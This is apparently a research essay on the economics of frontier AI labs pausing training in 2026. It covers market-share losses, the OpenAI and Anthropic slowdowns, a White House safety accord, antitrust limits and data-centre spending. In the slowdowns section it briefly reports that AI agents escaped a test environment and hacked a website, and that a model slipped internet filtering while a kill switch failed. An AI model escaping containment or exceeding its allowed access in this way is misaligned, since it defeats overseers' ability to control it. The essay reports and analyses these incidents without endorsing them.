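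A lab that has fallen behind can't catch up by spending alone. In March 2025 Lee counted xAI among the four likely leaders in the United States, but its Grok 4, released that July, scored slightly below GPT-5 despite a much larger training run. By May 2026 xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was earning money from a rival's success, because his company SpaceX had committed to lease a data centre to Anthropic for six months. The lease may have been a sensible use of spare capacity, but it suggests that a lab with good data centres and a weaker model can earn money by leasing them out, at least while other labs are still training.

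### Whether stopping caused the decline

All these histories are hard to interpret because companies that are already struggling are more likely to give up frontier training. Even if giving it up had no effect on their prospects, they would still do worse afterwards, on average, than companies that continued. Inflection fits this pattern well. 01.AI fits it less well because it had a highly ranked model, but it had only about $14 million in revenue to pay for the next one.

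It is fairer to compare each company with its own earlier performance. Pi's traffic was flat before Inflection changed direction, so the change had little growth to interrupt. Character.AI's subscription revenue was several times higher two years after the Google deal than shortly before it, although the company credits much of that growth to marketing. By this comparison, neither company is a clear example of a healthy business that declined because it stopped training frontier models.

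Character.AI and 01.AI moved to open-weight models that other companies kept improving, and Inflection continued to train models at a smaller scale. None of them kept selling a frozen model, so the estimates from OpenRouter, which are about a lab whose product stays the same, don't directly apply to them.

A frontier lab could copy them. If open-weight developers caught up with its last model within three to ten months, the lab could switch to one of their models and keep its apps, contracts and sales staff. That would slow the loss of customers, especially consumers, who may be more attached to an app than to its model. But the lab would be selling the same model as many other companies, so it would probably lose most of its inference margin. It would become a software company with very large computing contracts. And if every lab had stopped, the open-weight models might not improve fast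 enough to be worth adopting.

No market leader has yet stopped training larger models for long. The most informative case would be a lab with fast-growing revenue that stopped for reasons unrelated to its business, such as a court order or fear of what its next model might do. Some of the pauses of 2026 came close, but they lasted only weeks.

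## The slowdowns of 2026: what happened when leading labs held back

OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a large training run once. Both companies were growing fast, and neither had an agreement that its rivals would also hold back. These episodes are the closest thing to a test of the argument that a lab may lose its market if it stops training larger models. The test was mild, because both labs kept improving their models and selling the ones they already had.

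### What stopped and what continued

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to sell and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued. In early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

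Some of the costs will continue after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that monitoring inference with its new software takes about 20 percent as much computation as the inference itself.

The second slowdown began on 20 September, when an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It kept selling throughout the pause, and on 29 September it launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

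Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He said the slowdown did not follow an incident. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

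Amodei announced two other restrictions at the same time. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, sales |
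| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales, product launches |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research, sales |

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the slowdown were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, which is consistent with the first commenter's suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

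### What a six-week delay should cost

The estimates from OpenRouter imply that a lab that stops improving its models alone loses 2.07 log points of market share a year. Over six weeks, that comes to

2.07 × 6/52 = 0.24 log points,

or 21 percent of its share. The margin of error in the original estimate gives a range of 16 to 26 percent. If half of the lab's revenue comes from customers who leave at a fifth of the speed, the loss is about 13 percent. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so losing a fifth of it for good would cost about $14 billion a year.

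Delaying a training run should hurt a lab's sales much less. The lab can keep selling its existing models, and it can still refine and release models from earlier runs. Customers also wouldn't have had the new model yet. If the postponed run had started in November and taken three months, it would have finished in February, and the model would then have needed further refinement before release. Any loss of customers would therefore come in 2027, when the new model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

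The size of that loss depends on how far the delay sets the lab back. The 21 percent figure is based on the lab falling a full six weeks behind its old schedule. But even a lab with a frozen training budget would keep improving at roughly half its rivals' pace, which suggests a setback closer to three weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic is postponing one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas with help from existing models, so they will have better methods when the run starts.

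| How far the lab falls behind its old schedule | Share it would lose |
|---|---|
| Six weeks, if nothing improves during the delay | 21% |
| Three weeks, if research supplies half of the progress | 11% |
| Two to three days, as in the AI Futures Project's model | 1–2% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because Lifland's estimate is about dangerous capabilities, not the quality of the models that customers buy. If the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, the company will lose few customers as a result, but everyone else will get little extra time to prepare. Anthropic could still benefit from having better security in place before the new model exists, and an estimate in days doesn't measure that benefit.

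These losses would grow if AI progress sped up. METR thinks Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as they were before late 2025. If the whole frontier moved at twice the pace in the OpenRouter estimate, a lab that made no progress for six weeks would lose 38 percent of its share instead of 21 percent.

Anthropic's pause on releases could be more expensive than its training delay. An unreleased model earns nothing from most customers while rivals' models catch up with it, and those customers can't tell the lab apart from one that has stopped improving. If Anthropic had a better model ready and held it back for six weeks, 21 percent would be a more realistic estimate of the loss. Amodei tied the end of the pause to better filters rather than a date, so the cost depends on how long the filters take to build.

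### What investors, customers and rivals did

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November, opened roughly 7 percent higher after the announcement, according to Nolan. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, which implies a price of about $91.50 before the news. The shares had first sold at $83 and had dipped below that the previous week, so they were already recovering when Amodei published his essay.

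Investors evidently did not expect Anthropic to lose a fifth of its customers because of the delay. The rise in its share price is otherwise hard to interpret. Amodei also proposed rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals, which investors may have welcomed. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have taken them as a sign that its unreleased models were strong. A new stock can also move several percent in a morning for no clear reason.

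OpenAI had no public share price during its slowdowns, but it was trying to raise money. Altman said in September that the company would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At about the same time, according to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. It is unlikely to have sought so much then if it expected a short halt to ruin it. But that valuation was an asking price, and investors may not have been willing to pay it.

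No published customer data isolate the effect of any of the three slowdowns, so the best evidence about OpenAI is the quality of its later models. On 17 November, less than seven weeks after the September halt ended, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI therefore stayed at the frontier despite two short pauses in three months, though it might have been ahead without them.

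*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. This interruption lasted longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, and it should have hurt business more than a training delay, because customers lost a product they were already using. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144 percent in the second quarter. Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third. Some customers who found another supplier in June may not have come back, but quarterly totals are too coarse to show whether that happened.

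Rivals didn't rush to follow OpenAI's example in August. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two companies might end up releasing models on different schedules as both prepared to sell shares. Three months later, Anthropic slowed down too. Because the two labs held back at different times, some of their competitive losses probably cancelled out. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks.

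Inflection and 01.AI lost researchers when they gave up frontier training, but the August pause may have helped OpenAI keep some of its own. OpenAI had been losing safety researchers while it pressed ahead, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was among several senior people who had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. Anthropic had the same problem in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A short pause may therefore help a lab keep some of its staff, even if a long one would drive others away.

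### The case for and against slowing alone

In two essays, Amodei distinguishes between what one lab can do and what needs the whole industry. In the first, published in September, he proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic reportedly takes the same position in its S-1, that most pacing has to be industry-wide.

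He also said he had not supported a pause earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now, so labs would not have known what to do with the extra time. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, which makes six weeks only a small start.

In the November essay, Amodei gives another reason for staying in the race. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competition pushes other labs to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He reports a similar effect with customers.

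Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a leader, and that a leading lab also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He thinks the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low, and that Anthropic could exert much of the same influence from second place.

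The recruitment example works because attracting good researchers makes up for at least some of what a lab gives up by adopting the practice. Competition can spread audits, monitoring and published risk reports in this way, but it is less likely to spread a long halt in training, because a rival that keeps training can take the lab's customers. When labs face a prisoner's dilemma, a good example changes the outcome only if following it makes holding back more profitable than training.

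One of StanislavKrym's commenters, RogerDearnaley, also used numbers to make a safety argument against stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful lab builds it first, but only 60 percent if someone else does. The careful lab then makes a good outcome less likely by dropping out. The argument depends on those percentages and on the lab being more careful than its rivals, which every lab may believe of itself. It also assumes that the lab must either continue or drop out entirely, but a lab could delay for six weeks without losing the race if it kept most of its lead.

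Many lab employees share the view that no lab will stop alone. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,386 signatures by late 2026. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote next to his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. A public list of names could help by itself if each lab would hold back once it trusted the others to do the same (a stag hunt), but not if each would gain by continuing whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma).

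The petition was also not quite a revolt by employees. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported.

Critics see self-interest in Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Rules requiring audits, for example, would make rivals do what Anthropic already did. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares. Economics supports part of this argument, because a joint slowdown tends to preserve labs' existing market shares, which benefits the leader most.

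Karpf wrote two months before Anthropic delayed its own training run. If that delay was genuine, Anthropic has accepted at least a small disadvantage that its rivals did not. But it waited until it was ahead again and its shares were trading, when a delay would hurt it least. The New York legislator Alex Bores makes a related complaint about OpenAI, which he says worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits while its leaders called for restraint.

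Other critics think the companies are offering too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving towards a cliff in fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. After Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, an assumption he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

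In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the US government's objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. Even if six weeks of delay meant six weeks of lost progress, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Raschka's measurements put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind, in which case the delay would use up nearly half the lead. Bessent's objection is therefore much stronger against a year-long pause than against Anthropic's six-week delay.

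### What the White House accord commits labs to

The nearest thing to a joint agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls:

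1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

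The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that some of these measures might become law. They did not agree to train less, release models more slowly or stop under any particular conditions. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed already had several of the accord's measures in place. That made the accord easy to sign, and it offers little protection to a lab that slows down when its rivals don't. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and treated the matter as settled.

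Regular meetings might still be useful, even though the executives can't safely use them to agree to slow down. The executives could learn which safeguards their rivals find necessary and how long those take to build, which would make it easier to set a common standard later.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any harm. A joint pause could look very much like such an agreement. In the hypothetical market with two labs, stopping together raised profits at customers' expense, as a cartel does.

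Good intentions may not protect labs that agree to a joint pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected that argument because companies can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The labs' argument for a joint pause is similar. Shared safety tests would be easier to defend, because they don't limit how much anyone trains or sells.

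Informal government approval wouldn't necessarily protect the labs either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had worked together to keep petrol prices up, although the companies said federal officials had known and approved. The White House accord has no statute behind it, so the labs would be taking a risk by using its meetings to agree on limits.

Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A lab can decide to pause on its own and announce it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and its rivals can make their own decisions in response. Labs can also lobby together for a law, and Congress could go further and authorise an agreement. The US government set a precedent in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate the supply of medical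 equipment under federal supervision, with some protection against antitrust suits.

### What a law could require

A law that requires every lab to slow down avoids the antitrust problem, because the labs haven't made an agreement with each other. It also removes most of the commercial disadvantage of holding back, at least among the companies it covers. Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He would also let the government block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

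He also suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. This rule would threaten revenue less than a ban on training, because the lab could still sell the model during the wait. But a lab that adopted the rule alone would later fall behind, as rivals used their newest models to advance their research.

Forecasters disagree with Amodei about whether such waits would be long enough. The table combines Lifland's median estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses a version of the same forecasting model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

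| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays in the later columns are longer than the wait itself because lost research time compounds from one model to the next. They are still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. The estimates also assume that labs apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has so far promised a 14-day wait as an experiment.

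Lifland would rather limit how much computation labs may use for AI research. Gan's model suggests why a common limit might achieve more, since such a limit stretched the most dangerous period in the model from 18 months to 69. Amodei prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. That approach lets a careful lab continue, but officials must judge whether its evidence is good enough. During its September halt, OpenAI proposed something similar in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*: labs would produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that nobody can yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

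Liability could slow labs down without any limit on training. If a lab had to pay for more of the harm its models cause, it would have a reason to be careful whatever its rivals did. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability rules alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough by itself, since a lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

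### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A joint slowdown lasts only if labs can detect cheating fairly quickly, and the slowdowns of 2026 show that they are far from able to. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's delay only when the company chose to announce it at the end of November, and they could only speculate about whether the delay had changed anything. Labs' internal controls have improved faster than their ability to check on each other. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, but by November the company said it could halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps OpenAI stop its own models, but it doesn't let rivals verify that OpenAI has done so.

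Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun working with. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines, so evaluators who depend on a lab's permission would be weaker. He also worries that if evaluators earn far less than the staff beside them, many will eventually want jobs at the lab, and that if they earn the same, they may depend on people who have invested in the lab.

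To verify a pause, evaluators would mainly need to see what a lab's chips are doing, which is easier to check than a model's intentions. They wouldn't need to settle the hardest questions about whether a model is safe. Access to one lab would not be enough, because each company would want to know about all the others.

### China and the companies outside an agreement

An agreement between American labs would leave Chinese developers free to continue. At the OpenRouter rates, a lab that stopped alone for six weeks would lose 21 percent of its share. If every proprietary lab and the developers of paid open-weight models stopped with it, it would lose about 6 percent. An agreement among only the four leading US labs would help much less, because their closed models handle 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. If everyone else kept improving at the old pace, each of the four would lose about 22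 percent of its share in six weeks, compared with about 26 percent for one of average size that stopped alone in the same market. The 26 percent is higher than the earlier 21 percent because each lab has a smaller share when measured by traffic, so improving rivals hold more of the market. The 22 percent is probably too high, since many of the other developers learn from the leading labs' models and would slow down without them. Even so, a purely American agreement might do little to protect the labs' revenue.

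Washington and Beijing have taken only small steps. Amodei praises the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that wouldn't limit anyone's training. When he called for pacing in September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported him within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already opposed the idea. Parekh wrote that neither government took it up.

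Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from China's position. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and wants to protect that lead with tighter chip controls. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

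## Industry figures and projections: what the race does to spending and market structure

Other companies build and finance most of the data centres that the labs use, so a long slowdown in training would affect far more than the labs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital equipment (long-lasting assets, here mostly chips, servers and buildings) in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table gives each company's spending in that quarter and its forecasts for all of 2026, in billions of dollars.

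| Company | Third quarter | Full-year forecast in January | Full-year forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The four companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending could reach a trillion dollars "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

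The labs' revenue is small by comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in nearly $11 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 8 percent of what the four companies spent on equipment in those months. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If OpenAI's had nearly tripled in six months to match it, the two labs' combined revenue would have equaled 16 percent of the four companies' capital spending that quarter.

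That comparison makes the spending look more reckless than it is, because the four companies have many other customers and the equipment will earn money for several years. Google spends about 65 percent of its technical budget on servers and networking gear, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If all four companies divide their money this way and data centres last 20 years on average, their 2026 purchases will cost about $92 billion a year in depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years of use. If the servers last only three years, the cost will be $171 billion a year until they need replacing. These figures exclude electricity, staff, interest and the depreciation on equipment bought in other years.

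### Borrowing and long-term promises

Until this year, the four big cloud companies could pay for much of the expansion out of their own cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a shortfall of $42.4 billion. If the four raised their spending from about $730 billion to a trillion, their current free cash flow would cover less than a quarter of the increase. The rest would have to come from higher sales or more borrowing.

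The US Federal Reserve examined this borrowing in its November 2026 report on financial stability. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that by October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing during the year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

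The Fed also counted over $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt in the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases they have signed but not yet started. The other $2 trillion or more consists of take-or-pay contracts, in which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and residual value guarantees, in which a company promises to make up the difference if a chip or building is worth less than expected.

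The $3 trillion is a maximum, and it adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the figure from the companies' filings and found that most of it is for their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up only about 4 percent. Adding the labs' promises to the total could count the same data centre twice, because Anthropic has promised to pay Google for cloud computing, and Google has promised to pay its own suppliers for equipment and capacity.

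### Whether the race spends too much

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 76 to 86 percent of what labs spend on new model versions in a year only replaces value lost as competition makes older versions obsolete. Customers still gain from this spending, since a version usually becomes obsolete because they have found something better. The economists conclude that, with rivals' plans held fixed, labs in the race invest too little from society's point of view.

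Their conclusion depends on the relative size of two effects. A lab that improves its models takes profit from its rivals, an effect called business stealing, which encourages it to spend too much on better models. But the lab can't charge buyers for the whole improvement, which encourages it to spend too little. Zhang and colleagues find that the profit taken from rivals is about 74 percent as large as the benefit buyers receive without paying.

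The ratio comes from the market they considered earlier, in which three labs each hold 27 percent and free or cheap alternatives hold 19 percent. A lab that improves its model draws customers from everyone else in proportion to their size. Of the 73 percent it doesn't already hold, its two rivals have 54. If the labs charge the prices that earn them the most, then

profit taken from rivals ÷ unpaid benefit to buyers = 54 ÷ 73 = 0.74.

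The ratio is below one because a customer who switches from a free or open-weight model doesn't reduce any rival lab's profit. Without such models, the two effects would cancel exactly.

Suppose the market is worth $100 billion a year, of which the lab's revenue is $27 billion. The lab could make an improvement that its buyers value as much as a 1 percent price cut. On the economists' estimates, buyers would gain $270 million and rivals would lose about $200 million of profit. The lab's own profit would rise by about $400 million, partly from new customers and partly because people use a better model more. Society would gain $470 million in total, roughly 17 percent more than the lab. If the improvement costs $430 million, the lab will not make it, even though society would benefit.

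How far the ratio falls below one is uncertain, because the economists couldn't measure buyers' sensitivity to price precisely. Across their estimates, and with profit margins of 40 to 80 percent, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89. With the highest of those estimates and the 85 percent margin in Anthropic's accounts, it would be about 0.94, close to one, where the conclusion reverses. Better open-weight models would lower the ratio, to 0.51 if the alternatives' share doubled to 39 percent.

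Labs also respond to each other, so Zhang and colleagues tested the conclusion in a simulated market where two labs decide each month whether to release a new version. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each competing lab releases four versions a year. A planner who valued buyers' gains as well as profits would want six to twelve, depending on the weight given to buyers. A cartel maximising the labs' joint profit would release three. The ranking of the three release rates is the same when a release costs 4 percent, but at costs between 1 and 3 percent the simulation never stabilises.

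The planner in these calculations counts only profits, buyers' gains and the cost of computing. Including accidents, misuse and other harms to outsiders could easily change the answer. In the $100 billion market, the improvement was worth about $70 million more to society than to the lab. If it also raised the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 14,000, the expected damage would cancel that difference, and with any greater risk the lab would be investing too much. Better models may also benefit some outsiders, but nobody has measured these harms and benefits well enough to say which are larger.

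The calculations also don't show whether $730 billion a year is too much to spend on data centres, because they assume that labs know how customers will respond to a better model. Investors who overestimate demand can build too many data centres even in an industry that invests too little in better models.

### Why growth has not brought more leading labs

If the cost of competing on quality rises with the size of the market, as in Sutton's theory, growth need not bring more leading labs. Data from OpenRouter fit that prediction. Its customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026. Yet of the 41 developers in the economists' data, only three held more than 5 percent of paid revenue throughout the year to May 2026. In a typical week, the ten best-selling model versions brought in 88 percent of the revenue. The Herfindahl index, which measures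 concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, averaged 0.35 across developers in early 2026, about the same as in a market split equally among three firms.

The three were not equal for long, though. Anthropic's share moved between a third and two thirds of revenue, and the developer with the highest weekly revenue changed eleven times in a little over two years. The demand estimates suggest why the shares are so unstable. A lab with 27 percent of the market would rise to 46 percent if it got 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals, or about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, and would drop to 14 percent if it fell that far behind. In the economists' simulations, a lab that far behind invests almost nothing, while one that far ahead keeps up with the frontier, so a small lead or lag can decide whether a lab goes on competing.

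Inflection and 01.AI gave up frontier training while the market was growing fast, and analysts still count only three frontier labs in the United States. These facts fit Sutton's mechanism, but economies of scale would also keep the number of labs small, so they don't prove that rising quality costs are responsible. Comparing uses gives better evidence, because Sutton's mechanism should be strong only where buyers care about quality. In OpenRouter's coding apps, a model's share depends heavily on its capability, but Zhang and colleagues could not detect any effect in role-play apps. Many different developers make the cheap models that handle most of OpenRouter's traffic.

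The number of frontier labs could still change if the cost of training and the size of the market grow at different rates. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, projects that a frontier training run will cost about $18 billion in 2030, up from $1.5 billion in 2026, or $38 billion if the current shortage of memory chips lasts that long. If the industry's profit before training costs doubles every year, it will grow sixteenfold by 2030, and a market that supports three labs today would support four at the lower training cost but only two at the higher one. Labs may instead spend the extra profit on training even larger models, which would leave no room for a fourth lab.

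### Five projections and what they assume

Forecasts of the industry's structure differ mainly in what they assume about chips, switching costs and the value of being ahead.

| Projected outcome | What has to be true | Who would earn the most |
|---|---|---|
| A few giants dominate | Older chips stay cheap to run, and newcomers can't get them | Companies that already own many chips |
| The market splits into two tiers | Cheap models can do ordinary work, but some buyers still pay high prices for the best | Frontier labs at the top, owners of older chips below |
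| Models become a commodity | Larger training runs no longer produce a lead that customers will pay for | Companies that build applications |
| Cloud companies lock in customers | Models stop improving much, and switching is expensive | Cloud companies and the labs allied with them |
| Labs squeeze out other app makers | App makers depend on one lab's model | Labs with their own apps |

Matsuoka compares chips by the cost of moving a petabyte of data, because a chip generating text has to read the model's weights from memory over and over. A company that buys new Nvidia GB300 chips in 2026 pays about 17 cents per petabyte, including the purchase price. A company with older, paid-off H100 chips pays about 5 cents, mostly for operations and electricity. The owner of the older chips can charge a price between the two and make a profit, while the newcomer would lose money at that price. The gap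 narrows in 2027, then widens again as today's new chips are paid off. Google and Amazon would benefit from this more than a lab that rents most of its computing.

Matsuoka expects cheap open-weight models to run on those older chips and do most of the ordinary work. Matching the previous generation of frontier models would cost about $5 million by 2030, thousands of times less than training a new frontier model. Frontier labs could still make money from customers who need the best, but he thinks only 10 to 20 percent of tokens would earn premium prices. Customers already behave somewhat like this. Programmers on OpenRouter replace their models within weeks while translators keep old ones, and many companies send only their hardest requests to an expensive model. Matsuoka also assigns probabilities to five scenarios, based on his judgement rather than a tested model. He gives 25 percent to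 dominance by owners of older chips, 25 percent to a crash in which models become a commodity, and the remaining half to the other three scenarios combined.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, is much more confident that models are becoming a commodity. Grogan argues that better refinement, longer reasoning and software built around models have made huge pretraining runs unnecessary. One of the main examples is DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train, about a thousandth of what Amodei had predicted frontier training would cost by 2026. But that compares one company's reported cost with another's forecast for future models. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's o1, which suggests a large but less dramatic saving.

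Grogan also cites GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less pretraining than its predecessor. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that a later return to larger runs would hardly matter, since GPT-5 had already reached the frontier another way. OpenAI did return to larger runs, and its run for GPT-6 Astra was its largest so far, so it evidently thought the extra scale was worth the money.

Grogan explains such spending differently. A cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. The investor gets much of its money back as revenue, and the lab's heavy spending helps to justify a higher valuation in the next funding round. By February 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using its internal valuation models. This arrangement gives cloud companies a reason to encourage large training runs. It explains less about Anthropic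 since then, because the company's shares now trade on a public market and its customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, which they would hardly do for a commodity.

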